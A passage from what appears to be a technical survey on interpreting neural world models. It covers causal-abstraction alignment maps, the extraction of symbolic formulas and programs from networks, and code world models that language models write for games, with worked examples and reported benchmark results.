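The large numbers make the disagreement look somewhat greater than it is. Two circuits count as different even if they differ by only one connection, and two explanations count as incompatible if they place the same program in different units. XOR also has only four inputs (apart from the noise that the researchers added), so there are just 16 pairs of inputs to swap between, too few to exclude much. The perfect score for two different programs is more serious, because more swaps of the same kind would not have distinguished them.

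The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the width of the hidden layers increased from two units to five. Méloux and colleagues could not list all the circuits of a much larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, but its last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

### Maps flexible enough to fit anything

DAS allows only rotations, but causal abstraction, the theory behind it, has no such restriction. Under this theory, a program describes a network if some map between their states makes interventions on the two correspond. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if any invertible map is allowed, then under fairly weak assumptions every program that gives the same outputs as the network meets this condition, so the condition can't distinguish between such programs. The assumptions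 include that different inputs always lead to different hidden states, and that the hidden states can produce every possible output.

A flexible map can carry out the program's computation itself. For example, a network might store only the list of tokens it has seen and never keep a count. After three demonstrations, the trigger and one response, a map could compute from the list that two responses remain. If the analyst replaced this 2 with a 5, the inverse map could write a new list with six demonstrations and one response. The network would then produce five more responses, exactly as the Up-Down program would after the same swap. By this test, the network would have a count variable, even though the map did all the counting.

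Sutter and colleagues showed that this happens in practice. They applied flexible non-linear maps to language models with random weights and tested them on indirect object identification, the task of completing a sentence such as "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The maps reached an interchange accuracy of 100%, although untrained models cannot do the task. The maps also aligned the program with the smallest trained Pythia models, which cannot do the task either.

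More flexible maps can also hide real differences between layers. When Sutter and colleagues used them to repeat the original DAS experiment on an equality task, the first layer no longer stood out as the easiest to align with the program.

Requiring linear maps prevents this trivial result, but Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that networks encode some information non-linearly. A linear map would miss that information, while a map complex enough to capture it may appear to find a variable the network does not have. They call this the non-linear representation dilemma and see no principled way to decide how complex a map should be.

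### Ways to narrow the choice

Restricting the map is still the most direct remedy, and the counting experiments show that the restriction has to be fairly tight. General linear maps could not fit the progress-bar program perfectly, but they could fit both the Up-Down and the Up-Up program. Rotations distinguished those two programs in the Multi-Object networks but fit neither in the Same-Object GRUs. Since no single restriction suits every network, reporting scores for several kinds of map is more informative than choosing one.

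Untrained networks provide a useful baseline. Sutter and colleagues found that simpler maps became sufficient for a perfect score as a language model was trained. If a program needs an elaborate map before training but only a simple one afterwards, it probably describes something the network learned. A perfect score alone is much weaker evidence, because an untrained network can reach one too.

Testing the map on values left out of its training can expose one that works like a lookup table. McCoy and colleagues did this by withholding combinations of letters and positions. Grant and colleagues tested their maps on new swaps, but training and testing covered the same range of quantities. A stricter test would leave out, say, all swaps involving 13 from training. Even this would not catch every false alignment, because the map in the token-list example follows a general rule for counting tokens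 and would work for 13 as well.

DISCOVER avoids part of the problem because it fits the equation to the network's vectors and tests edits separately afterwards, so its training never rewards a successful edit. Replacing a transformer's entire hidden state avoids more of it, since this requires no learned map. The evidence that the small transformers keep no running count is therefore some of the most secure in this area, although it reveals little about what they do instead. The plot of the Same-Object GRU was also useful because it gave Grant and colleagues a reason to doubt an interchange accuracy of 99%.

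Méloux and colleagues also recommend combining several criteria. They suggest that an explanation should show that the parts of the network it leaves out have no effect on the behaviour. They doubt that choosing the smallest circuit is enough, because one extra unit is a poor reason to reject an entirely different algorithm.

In their experiments, training a network on several logic gates at once also reduced the number of interpretations per gate, although the decline was no longer statistically significant beyond four gates. This fits Huang and colleagues' earlier result on networks that had to produce an extra output.

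A more pragmatic reply is that an explanation need not be unique if it lets people predict and control the network. Someone who wants the Same-Object GRU to stop after seven responses can set the Up-Down count or adjust the Up-Up counts, and either edit will usually work. But the choice between the programs still matters when predicting how the network would respond to further training, as in the earlier example where the network also had to report the number of objects.

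## Interpretability: following, predicting and editing a world model

People can sometimes predict what a world model will do without being able to control it, or the reverse. Calling a world model "interpretable" is therefore vague unless the writer specifies which ability they mean and how to test it.

Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, made this complaint about machine learning as a whole. He found that researchers used "interpretable" for several different properties, often without defining it, and distinguished three kinds of transparency. A model is simulatable if a person can work through every calculation from the input and parameters in a reasonable time. It is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure, for example whether it provably reaches a single solution.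 Linear models have this property and deep networks lack it, but a proof about training does not help anyone understand the trained model.

### Four abilities and how to test them

The first two abilities below correspond to simulatability and decomposability. The other two matter because people want to use a world model as well as understand it.

| Ability | Test |
|---|---|
| Following | Give a person an input and a time limit, and check whether they reach the model's output by hand |
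| Assigning meaning | Ask what a part represents, then change the part and check whether the output changes as the answer implies |
| Predicting | Ask what the model will do in a new case, without letting the person work through every step |
| Editing | Ask a person to change one rule, then check that this rule changed and the others did not |

*Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) used tests of this kind on people reading formulas. Its survey had multiple-choice questions about a formula's output and other questions about how the formula behaves when one variable varies within an interval. The score was the share of correct answers.

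On the counting task, the Up-Down program passes all four tests easily. Each step takes one addition and a few comparisons, and a reader can predict that 500 objects will produce 500 responses. If the task changes so that each object requires two responses, a person can update the program by replacing `count + 1` with `count + 2`.

The 20-unit LSTM that Grant and colleagues trained is much harder to follow. An LSTM of that size has 1,600 weights between its units and uses all of them at every step, so following the longest sequence takes at least 65,600 multiplications, or about 180 hours at ten seconds each. Editing a rule is harder still, because the methods in the previous section change only the count at one moment in one run. A new rule requires changing how the network updates its state in every run, and any of the 1,600 weights may contribute to that.

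### Cases that separate "symbolic" from "interpretable"

A law of motion has continuous values and is still easy to read. Gorodetskiy, Mironov and Panov (2024), in *Model-based Policy Optimization using Symbolic World Model*, obtained this transition function for a motor-driven pendulum:

$$\dot\theta_{\text{new}}=\operatorname{clip}\big(\dot\theta+0.05\,(15\sin\theta+3\operatorname{clip}(u,2)),\;8\big).$$

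Here $\theta$ is the angle from upright, $\dot\theta$ is the angular velocity, $u$ is the motor's torque, and $\operatorname{clip}(a,b)$ keeps $a$ between $-b$ and $b$. If the pendulum is 30° from upright and moving at 1 radian per second, and the torque is 1, the new velocity is 1 + 0.05 × (7.5 + 3) = 1.525. The coefficient 15 represents gravity. To simulate the pendulum on the Moon, where gravity is about a sixth as strong, an editor would change the 15 to 2.5 and keep the motor term and the speed limit the same.

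A short formula can still produce results that are hard to predict. Under the rule "double the number and drop the whole-number part", for example, two runs that start at 0.300 and 0.301 are 0.488 apart after nine steps. Anyone can follow or edit this rule, but to predict where a run will be after 50 steps, they have to start from a very precise number and carry out all 50 steps.

A symbolic program can be too long for a person to follow. Reading 100,000 lines once, at five seconds per line, would take 139 hours. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) makes the same point about rules, which may each be simple but can be so numerous that nobody can work out the decision in their head. Whether anyone can edit such a program depends on how its author divided it up. Suppose it consists of 1,000 functions of 100 lines each. If each function depends only on the inputs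 listed in its first line, someone can change how friction works after reading a few of them. But if every function can alter variables that all the others read, 499,500 pairs of functions might interfere with each other.

A balanced decision tree with $2^{20}$ leaves, about a million, reaches any prediction after 20 yes-or-no questions. A person can follow a single prediction in a couple of minutes, but reading the whole tree would take months. Lipton therefore suggests two versions of simulatability, one based on the model's size and one based on the computation needed for a single prediction. He concludes that neither trees nor lists of rules are intrinsically interpretable, and that a compact neural network can be more transparent than a large tree.

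Such a tree can also be very hard to edit. If it predicts a game in which a locked door opens only when the agent has the key, and it tests for the key last, that test may appear in as many as 524,288 places. A designer who wants to remove the lock has to find and correct each one. Kumar and colleagues called this same defect "fracture" in neural networks.

A symbolic program is harder to interpret when its symbols have meaningless names. In *The Roles of Symbols in Neural-based AI*, Silver and Mitchell (2023) define a symbol as a mark that refers to a concept, and they consider symbols primarily a tool for communication. If someone renames `count` and `phase` to `v1` and `v2`, the Up-Down program runs exactly as before, but readers can no longer tell from the names what the variables mean. They can soon work out the meanings of two variables, but doing so for a thousand starts to resemble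 analyzing a neural network.

Learned discrete codes usually have this problem. In *Physically Interpretable World Models via Weakly Supervised Representation Learning*, Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin (2024) note that forcing a network to choose its latent state from a fixed list of vectors does not give those vectors meaning. Their world model also needs rough sensor estimates of quantities such as position and speed during training, which tie parts of the latent state to those quantities.

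A clearly named parameter can still mislead if its meaning depends on which other variables are in the model. Lipton gives the example of a linear model that predicts flu. The weight on vaccination can be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also includes old age, because old people are more likely both to get vaccinated and to fall ill. Calling that weight "the effect of vaccination" is therefore misleading.

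Judging by these cases, a model is easy to follow if its description is short, its parts are easy to interpret if they mean the same thing everywhere, and it is safe to edit if those parts are separable. Discrete values don't guarantee any of these properties, and the pendulum formula has them without using discrete values. Programs written by people often have all of them because those people worked to achieve them. Researchers who want readable models have to impose them too. For instance, *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) limits the depth of its decision trees so that a person can work through them.

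### Turning a learned dynamics model into a formula

One way to get a readable model is to train a network first and then convert it. *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases* (Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2020) applies this approach to simulated particles that attract or repel each other. It uses symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula that fits a set of data points.

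They began with a graph network, whose structure resembles Newtonian mechanics. For each pair of particles, a small network (the message function) computes a vector called a message. The graph network adds up the messages that reach each particle, and a second small network uses the sum to predict the particle's acceleration. The messages can therefore represent forces, although the training data doesn't label them as forces. Unlike a full world model, the graph network doesn't take actions as input, so it predicts only how the particles move without intervention.

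The next step was to keep the messages small. Each message had 100 numbers in the standard version but only two or three in the bottleneck version, matching the number of spatial dimensions. Two other versions kept all 100 but added a training penalty that discouraged the network from using most of them.

The researchers then recorded the most important message component in 5,000 examples, along with the masses, charges and positions that went into it. A genetic algorithm combined and mutated formulas to fit these records, and returned the best formula at each level of complexity. For a force that weakens in proportion to distance, some of the results were:

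| Complexity | Formula | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | $(10.7\,\Delta y-15.5\,m_2\Delta x)/r^2$ | 2.48 |
| 16 | $(4.59\,m_2\Delta y-15.5\,m_2\Delta x)/r^2$ | 0.47 |
| 22 | $(4.53\,m_2\Delta y-1.53\,\Delta x-15.0\,m_2\Delta x)/r^2-0.209$ | 0.38 |

Here $m_2$ is the mass of the other particle, $r$ is its distance, and $\Delta x$ and $\Delta y$ are the two components of its displacement. Cranmer and colleagues chose the formula in the middle row because it gives the largest proportional drop in error per unit of added complexity. It has the correct form. It mixes $\Delta x$ and $\Delta y$ because the network can store any invertible linear transformation of the force, just as the counting network could store any invertible mixture of its two counts.

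Finally, they put the formula into the model in place of the network it described, and fitted its constants to the data again.

Splitting the problem this way makes the search feasible. If two functions each have a billion candidate formulas, searching for both at once involves $10^{18}$ combinations, while searching for them separately involves only two billion formulas. When the researchers ran symbolic regression on a system of six particles, without a network, they got only meaningless equations.

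The success rate of symbolic regression depended almost entirely on the size of the messages. In a controlled comparison on eight systems, it recovered the force law from all eight bottleneck networks, six of the networks trained with one penalty, four of those trained with the other, and none of the standard networks. In one formula from a standard network, the force depended on whether the other particle was above or below, although the true force does not.

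The standard and bottleneck networks predicted accelerations about equally well on these systems, although they had learned different internal solutions. Only the bottleneck networks led to a readable law, and the researchers had to know or guess how compact that law was before training. No analysis after training produced a readable law from the standard networks.

Gorodetskiy and colleagues applied symbolic regression to a complete transition function, including actions. Their transformer takes observed transitions and outputs a formula for each coordinate of the next state. It found the exact pendulum formula, but only after training on 5,000 runs of that same pendulum. A general-purpose version produced formulas that an agent could learn from with less experience of the environment than DreamerV3 needed, but the structure of these formulas did not resemble the true dynamics. The researchers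 also designed the state variables by hand, and they say the method cannot handle problems with many interacting dimensions, such as controlling a humanoid robot.

### Extracting a program from a recurrent network

A formula has no memory, so it cannot replace a network that tracks a state over time. Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, introduced a method called MIPS that converts recurrent networks into Python programs automatically. It has four steps:

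1. It trains networks of different sizes and looks for the smallest one that performs the task perfectly.
2. It simplifies the weights. Relabelling the hidden state leaves the network's behaviour unchanged, so MIPS chooses a labelling in which the parts of the state interact as little as possible. It also rounds any weight within 0.01 of a whole number.
3. It converts hidden states into integers or bits. For instance, the gaps between the points 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7 are all multiples of 1.5, so the points probably represent 1, 2, 4 and 5.
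4. It lists how each integer state leads to the next, searches for the shortest formulas that reproduce the list, and puts them inside a loop.

The hidden states of one network that learned to add binary numbers formed four tight clusters. MIPS mapped these to two bits, the current output digit and the carry. The resulting program was the column addition that children learn, and Michaud and colleagues proved that it works for all binary numbers.

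Without the second step, simplification, MIPS can produce a short program with discrete variables that is nearly as opaque as the network. For a network that adds up the last five numbers it has seen, the simplified program stores those numbers in the variables `a` to `e` and outputs `a+b+c+d+e`. The unsimplified program has five variables that start at 198, −11, −3, 483 and 0. One of its lines is `next_e = a+b-e-187`, and its output is `-d+483`. Both programs give the same sums. To make the simplified program add up only the last four numbers, an editor can delete `+e` from its output line. The unsimplified program has no comparable term to delete, because none of its variables holds the oldest number by itself.

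MIPS solved 32 of 62 tasks. GPT-4 Turbo, then OpenAI's newest model, had three attempts per task to write a program from examples, and it solved 30. MIPS solved 13 tasks that GPT-4 Turbo did not. The benchmark contained only tasks the networks had already learned perfectly, so all 30 of MIPS's failures occurred when it tried to extract a program from a network.

Some failures came from noise. If a few entries in the list of states are wrong, no short formula fits the list, even when a person can see the pattern. Other failures occurred because the network had no discrete states. One task was to report whether 0 or 1 had appeared more often so far. A program could track the difference between the two totals, much like the Up-Down count, but Michaud and colleagues report that the network represented the information with continuous variables, and MIPS failed. So even when a short program can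 solve a task, a network trained on that task may not contain one that can be extracted.

Language models can now write a transition function directly, so both methods are mainly of historical interest as ways to obtain code. They still provide useful evidence about what networks learn, because an extracted program is supposed to describe a particular network, while a program written by a language model describes the environment.

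### Fidelity and what rounding loses

Fidelity is how closely a simplified model $g$ matches the original model $f$. If outputs either match or don't, it is

$$F=\Pr_{x\sim D}\big[g(x)=f(x)\big],$$

the probability that the two agree on an input drawn from a distribution $D$. Accuracy, by contrast, compares a model with the world. The choice of $D$ matters, because a rule that matches a network on ordinary inputs may differ from it on unusual ones, and a planner may go looking for unusual ones.

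The choice of output matters just as much. Suppose a network predicts what happens when a robot pushes a cup with a strength $s$ between 0 and 10, and it gives the cup a probability $s/10$ of falling. We round the network to the rule "the cup falls if the strength is above 5". The rule and the network agree on the more likely outcome at every strength except exactly 5, where the network gives both outcomes equal probability, so fidelity looks perfect.

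But the average difference between their probabilities is 25 percentage points. Suppose the robot has to push as hard as it can while keeping the risk below 5%. It will stay just under a strength of 0.5 if it uses the network, but with the rule it will choose 5 and knock over half the cups. The rule removed the information that the robot needed. The formula `p_fall = strength / 10` would have kept it, just as the variable `belief_open` kept the robot's uncertainty about the door.

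High fidelity also does not show that a simplified model computes its answers the way the original does. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, describes a model that predicts from age and criminal history whether a person will be arrested again. Both correlate with race in the data, so an explanation based on race could match most of the predictions even though the model never uses race. She adds that an explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and that one with perfect fidelity would make the original model unnecessary.

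Low fidelity to the network can even be an advantage for someone who cares about the world rather than the network. Cranmer and colleagues trained a graph network to predict how much matter surrounds a clump of dark matter. They withheld the 20% of clumps in the densest regions from training, then extracted a formula from the network.

| Model | Average error on training data | Average error on withheld clumps |
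|---|---|---|
| Graph network | 0.063 | 0.142 |
| Extracted formula | 0.081 | 0.089 |

The formula was somewhat less accurate than the network on familiar data but much more accurate out of distribution. This result comes from a single dataset that involves no dynamics. Even a short formula can be hard to interpret fully. The researchers could explain why nearby mass should matter but found other parts of their equation less clear. And if the network were the model in use, the formula's success on the withheld clumps would not be reassuring, because the network fails on them.

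### Rudin's argument against the trade-off

Rudin claims more broadly that people often assume a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability where none exists. She writes about decisions in areas such as medicine and criminal justice, and mainly about structured data, meaning tables whose columns already represent meaningful quantities. She argues that simple models usually perform about as well as complex ones on such data. When she worked on predicting electrical failures in New York City, the algorithms differed in accuracy by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Reading the models revealed errors in the data, and correcting them improved accuracy more than any change of algorithm did.

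Her best-known example concerns COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to estimate whether a person will be arrested again. It requires more than 130 items of information. On data from Broward County in Florida, a list of three rules based on age, sex and previous offences was about equally accurate. An algorithm found this list by minimizing

$$\text{share of wrong predictions}+\lambda\times\text{number of rules}.$$

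With $\lambda=0.01$, for example, another rule is worth adding only if it lowers the error rate by more than one percentage point. Experts designed COMPAS by hand, and Rudin says it might well be interpretable if the company published it. The comparison shows that a long secret model can have no advantage over a short public one, but it is weaker evidence about neural networks.

Her explanation for why simple models do so well uses the Rashomon set mentioned earlier. Let $L(f)$ be the error of a model $f$, and let $f^*$ be the best model in a class $\mathcal F$. The Rashomon set consists of all models that are nearly as good:

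$$R_\varepsilon=\{f\in\mathcal F : L(f)\le L(f^*)+\varepsilon\}.$$

Many different models often fit limited data about equally well. A set of models this large and varied probably contains at least one simple model.

A rough calculation shows how the size of the Rashomon set affects its chance of containing a simple model. Suppose 10,000 simple models are scattered at random among all the models in the class. If the Rashomon set contains one in every thousand models, it has a more than 99.99% chance of including at least one simple model. If it contains one in every million, the chance is about 1%. Simple models are not scattered at random, and Rudin presents the argument as a theory that may or may not hold. She acknowledges that finding the simple model can take a lot of computation and expert knowledge.

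The argument applies only partly to world models. Small differences in accuracy may not matter for a single decision, but they grow over a rollout. If errors are independent, a model that gets 99% of steps right completes 61% of 50-step rollouts without a mistake, while one that gets 98% right completes 36%. Among models with similar one-step accuracy, therefore, considerably fewer have similar accuracy over 50 steps.

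The argument is unnecessary for a deterministic game with short rules, because the rules are a simple and perfectly accurate model. Similarly, the short force law in Cranmer and colleagues' particle simulations was one of the accurate models, and the bottleneck led training to a network close to it.

### The objection from perception and language

Rudin's claim is weakest where the input has no meaningful columns. Nobody knows a short program that recognizes a cup in a photograph or predicts how a person will answer a question. *Interpretability in ML*, an overview on the AI Alignment Forum, describes a decision tree that classified handwritten digits by readable features, such as the number of corners, and performed poorly. A tree of the same size that used the brightness of individual pixels did much better, with 50% accuracy. Its depth was only three, so it was easy to follow, but there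 was no apparent reason why it tested those particular pixels.

Lipton describes the same problem for linear models. They often need heavily engineered inputs to compete with neural networks, and these inputs become incomprehensible even though the weights remain simple. He also warns that a strict demand for transparency could rule out any model that matches human abilities on complex tasks.

Rudin answers that the definition of interpretability has to suit the subject. She describes an image classifier that compares parts of a photograph with parts of its training images, such as the head or throat of a particular sparrow, and adds up the similarities. It was about as accurate as the network it was based on. A reader can see which parts the classifier matched and how much each contributed to the result. But a deep network still produces the features the classifier compares, so the reader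 cannot follow why two parts count as similar.

A simple model may exist that no one has found. But programmers tried for decades to write rules for vision and language, and McCoy and colleagues acknowledge that neural networks outperform every known symbolic algorithm on many language tasks.

For a world model, this objection applies most directly to grounding. A robot may need a large encoder network to locate the cup, even if a one-line formula can then describe how the cup moves. The successful conversions all started with grounding already solved. Cranmer and colleagues gave their networks masses and positions, Gorodetskiy and colleagues wrote the function that turned observations into states, and the networks in the MIPS benchmark received integers and bits.

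## World models written as programs

A language model writes a code world model from a description of the environment, recorded transitions, or both. Running the finished code is far faster than having the language model predict every step. In a test reported in *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (Schwoebel, Semenec and colleagues, 2026), the code computed about 15,000 steps per second, while the language model that had written it took about three seconds per step.

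### The synthesis loop

Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025), in *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, applied the method to board and card games at Google DeepMind. Their version has four steps:

1. An agent plays a few games with random moves and records every state, action and next state.
2. A language model reads the rules and the recordings. It then writes a program that updates the state, lists the legal actions, assigns rewards and detects the end of the game.
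3. Each recorded transition becomes a test, which runs the program on the recorded state and action and compares the result with the recorded next state. If a test fails, the language model receives the error message and writes a new version. This continues until every test passes or the budget of calls runs out.
4. A planner uses the accepted program to look ahead. Lehrach and colleagues used Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many continuations and concentrates on the moves that have worked best so far.

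Repeatedly repairing the same program can lead to a dead end. Lehrach and colleagues therefore kept a tree of versions and chose which one to repair next at random, favouring versions that passed many tests or had undergone few repairs.

As an example, imagine a corridor with cells numbered 0 to 4. The agent starts in cell 1, a key lies in cell 0, a locked door separates cells 2 and 3, and the goal is cell 4. A correct transition function is:

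```
if action is left and position > 0:
    position = position - 1
if action is right and position < 4:
    if position is not 2 or door_open:
        position = position + 1
if action is pick_up and position is 0:
    has_key = true
if action is open and position is 2 and has_key:
    door_open = true
```

A planner that searches with this program finds a plan of seven actions: left, pick up, right, right, open, right, right.

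Suppose the language model leaves out `and has_key`. The corridor has 11 reachable states and four actions, which makes 44 transitions, and the faulty program predicts 43 of them correctly. But the planner finds a shorter plan (right, open, right, right) that depends on the one wrong transition, so an agent that follows it ends up in front of a closed door.

The tests catch this fault only if someone tried to open the door without the key in one of the recorded games. The error message then shows that the door should have stayed closed, and the repair is easy. An agent that keeps learning while it acts will also find the fault quickly, because its plan will lead it to try the door without the key. The opposite fault is harder to find, because if the program had no rule for opening doors, the planner would find no route to the goal and the agent would have no reason to try the door.

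*When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (2026) studies world models that language models write as programs for games. It concludes that high accuracy on randomly played games does not guarantee that a program is good enough to use for playing the game.

### From simple grids to card games

WorldCoder (Tang, Key and Ellis, 2024), an early system of this kind, wrote the whole transition function as one Python program and repaired the program when it contradicted an observation. *Generating Code World Models with Large Language Models Guided by Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Dainese, Merler and colleagues, 2024) presents a similar method. According to *PoE-World* (Piriyakulkij, Liang and colleagues, 2025), methods of this type had not succeeded beyond text games and simple grids.

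Lehrach and colleagues extended the approach to games with chance and hidden cards. They gave the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro the rules of ten games, four of which they had invented, and five recordings of each. In five of the games, both players can see the whole state. The model's programs for four of these predicted all 10,000 new test transitions correctly, and its backgammon program predicted 99.93% correctly.

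The researchers then had a planner use each program to play against Gemini 2.5 Pro, which chose its moves directly, and against the same kind of planner using the game's true code.

| Game | Wins against Gemini, of 200 | Wins by forfeit | Wins and losses against the true code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backgammon | 200 | 200 | 7.5% and 92.5% |
| Connect Four | 200 | 3 | 48.5% and 51.5% |
| Tic-tac-toe | 5 (the rest were draws) | 0 | 0% and 0% |
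| Generalized tic-tac-toe | 182 | 0 | 62.5% and 37.5% |
| Generalized chess | 200 | 189 | 33.5% and 30% |

Gemini forfeited when it failed to make a legal move, and the match software did not give it a list of legal moves. A program that lists them is an advantage, but wins by forfeit are weak evidence about the quality of play. Connect Four and generalized tic-tac-toe are better evidence that planning with the program beat letting Gemini choose moves itself.

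Surprisingly, Lehrach and colleagues' planner lost more than 90% of its backgammon games against a planner using the true code, even though its program was 99.93% accurate and they describe the two planners as evenly matched. The reason is not clear from the published figures.

Card games need another program, because the player cannot see the full state. Lehrach and colleagues had Gemini write one that guesses a complete history of the game, including the hidden deals. A test then runs the world model on that history and checks that it reproduces what the player saw. Passing the test shows that the guess is possible, but not that the program makes each guess with the right probability. For example, if the deck contains a jack, a queen and a king, and the player holds the king, a program that always guessed that the opponent had the jack would pass every test.

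The method failed on gin rummy, which has a complicated scoring phase. After 500 calls to Gemini, the programs predicted only 75% or 79% of new transitions correctly (the paper gives both figures). The planner forfeited 94% of its games against an opponent using the game's true code, though it beat Gemini, which forfeited almost every game.

### Products of small programs

One large program becomes harder to write and repair as the environment gets more complicated. For PoE-World, Piriyakulkij and colleagues instead had a language model write hundreds of small programs, each for one regularity. In a video game, for instance, one program might set the player's speed after a jump. "PoE" stands for "product of experts", where the experts are the small programs.

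The language model writes ordinary deterministic code, and the system converts it into probabilities. If a program sets an attribute to some value, that value gets most of the probability and the other values share the rest. If a program does not mention an attribute, all its values are equally likely. The combined probability that an attribute takes the value $v$ is

$$p(v)=\frac{1}{Z}\prod_i p_i(v)^{\theta_i},$$

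where $p_i(v)$ is the probability from program $i$, $\theta_i$ is that program's learned weight, and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose some doors in the corridor world have rusty locks, and two rules apply when an agent with the key tries to open one. The key rule gives the door a 90% chance of opening, or odds of 9 to 1. The rust rule gives it a 20% chance, or odds of 1 to 4. The combined odds are

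$$9^{\theta_{\text{key}}}\times\left(\tfrac14\right)^{\theta_{\text{rust}}}.$$

If both weights are 1, the odds that the door opens are 2.25 to 1, a probability of 69%. Reducing the rust rule's weight to 0.5 raises the probability to 82%, and reducing the weight to 0 raises it to 90%. A rule about something else, such as how the agent walks, gives "open" and "closed" equal probability, so it multiplies the odds by 1 whatever its weight.

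Training chooses the weights that make the observed transitions most probable, subject to a penalty on large weights. Without the penalty, if ordinary doors opened in 90% of attempts and rusty ones in 60%, the key rule would get a weight of 1 and the rust rule about 1.29.

A symbolic model can therefore express degrees of belief again, using the same arithmetic as the robot's door sensor. The door is still either open or closed in every predicted state. Only the weights are continuous, and each belongs to a rule that a person can read. But predicting what a door will do requires the weights of all the rules that mention doors, and the model for one Atari game was over 4,000 lines long.

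The formula also treats attributes as independent once the history is known. If a rusty door has a 60% chance of opening and an alarm rings exactly when it opens, drawing the two events separately would produce an impossible combination, such as a ringing alarm with a closed door, in 48% of predictions. PoE-World can exclude some impossible scenes using extra programs called hard constraints, such as one that requires a player on a rope to be lined up with the rope's centre.

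Piriyakulkij and colleagues tested PoE-World on Pong and on Montezuma's Revenge, where a player must take at least 100 actions to earn the first reward, a key. The system learned from a demonstration of less than a minute and at most 3,000 further steps. On random frames from Montezuma's Revenge, its prediction of the next observation was exactly right 31% of the time, compared with 10% for WorldCoder. WorldCoder's program was under 100 lines long, and it let the player fly and fire bullets that do not exist in the game.

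PoE-World was the only system tested that obtained the key. PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that uses no world model, had not obtained it after 20 million steps. However, PoE-World's planner succeeded in only five of nine attempts, and its perfect score in the main results was based on three attempts per learned model. In Pong, where the first side to reach 21 points wins, PoE-World lost by 12 points on average. WorldCoder lost by 17, and PPO won by 17 after 20 million steps.

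Without the hard constraints, the success rate in Montezuma's Revenge fell from five in nine to two in nine, although the accuracy of single predictions hardly changed. Nine attempts are too few to be certain, but the faulty corridor program shows how a small difference in accuracy can decide whether a plan works.

*One Life to Learn* (Khan, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) tries a similar model in a harder environment. Its system, OneLife, learns from a single episode of a version of Crafter, a survival game in which players gather materials, make tools and fight zombies that move partly at random. OneLife receives no rewards or goals specific to the game. Each of its rules has a precondition and an effect, and makes no prediction when the precondition is false.

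The researchers tested whether models could pick out the true next state from a list of 7 to 11 candidates. OneLife did best, but ranked the true state first only 18.7% of the time. Fitting the weights of the same rules with PoE-World's method gave 10.8%, and random guessing gave 8.5%. WorldCoder, which assumes a deterministic world, scored zero.

Khan and colleagues suggest that PoE-World does worse partly because its irrelevant rules give every value the same probability instead of making no prediction. But equal probabilities cancel out in the formula above, so the difference in performance may have another cause.

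OneLife did better at comparing plans. In each of three scenarios, it correctly identified the better of two plans, such as making a sword before fighting zombies rather than fighting unarmed. Random guessing would get all three right one time in eight.

### Inventing predicates

Systems based on formal logic can learn rules without a language model. *Continual Learning and Refinement of Causal Models through Dynamic Predicate Invention* (Crespo-Fernández, Ray and colleagues, 2026) represents a state as a set of facts, such as `lava(cell_7)`. Here, `lava` is a predicate, a named condition that is true of some things and false of others. Predicate invention means defining new predicates by combining existing ones.

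The system predicts each step and compares the prediction with what happened. If something changed that no rule predicted, it builds new rules that would explain the change. If a predicted change did not happen, it deletes the rules that predicted it. It assumes that everything stays the same unless a rule predicts a change, so it doesn't need rules for things that don't change.

The system builds rules from templates. One template allows a new predicate that is true of X and Y whenever one existing predicate is true of X and Y and another is true of Y. Filling it with movement and lava gives:

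```
p5(agent, cell) if moving(agent, cell) and lava(cell)
```

The system invented the predicate `p5`, which means "moving into lava", and used it to predict when the agent dies. It also invented a predicate for moving, which it reused in the rule for ordinary movement.

On a 10 × 10 lava-crossing task, the system settled on 43 rules and definitions by step 23. It died once and reached the goal in its second episode, whereas PPO first succeeded in episode 129. The same rules also worked on a larger grid without further training.

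The comparison with PPO isn't entirely fair, because people gave the symbolic system its rule templates, its basic predicates and their types. The system also assumes the environment is deterministic and the agent can see all of it. As with the renamed counting program, a person has to work out what names like `p5` mean from their definitions.

### Programs for games with unknown rules

ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, consists of games whose rules players have to discover by acting. *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that writes a Python model of each game, checks it against its observations, simplifies the code and plans with it before acting. The agent completed 8 of the 25 public games with the language model GPT-5.4 and 15 with GPT-5.5. Both versions wrote in Python, so the limits of Python cannot explain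 the difference. GPT-5.5 may have done better because it was better at exploring and planning as well as at writing programs.

Two months later, Lehmann, Aioanei and Vahdati (2026) reported in *Tycho* that they had completed all 25 public games with GPT-5.6 Sol. Their agents can also bypass the program and reason about the game directly, so this result does not show that an agent needs a code world model. They argue that strong play partly depends on judging when a model is worth building or using. They compared direct reasoning with three ways of using a program, but ran each only once per game. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) is also about whether agents need code world models.

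### Exact rollouts compared with step-by-step prediction

Schwoebel and colleagues compared code with step-by-step prediction in three small worlds: a software team that accumulates technical debt and bugs, a shared orchard, and a triage queue. They gave a language model with 7 billion parameters the written rules of each world, and it either turned them into a program once or used them to predict every next state directly. The programs were exact in all 24 rollouts of 20 steps, while the direct predictions were exact in none.

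The 24 successes are weaker evidence than they appear because they came from only three programs, one written by the 7B model for each world. A correct program was bound to get all eight rollouts in its world right. The researchers' 95% confidence interval for the success rate has a lower bound of 86%, but the same formula gives a lower bound of only 44% for three successes out of three.

The program also worked far outside the usual range of values. It got every test transition right, both for ordinary values and for values ten times as large. A small neural network trained on 10,000 transitions from the software world got 50% exactly right for ordinary values and 0% for the larger ones.

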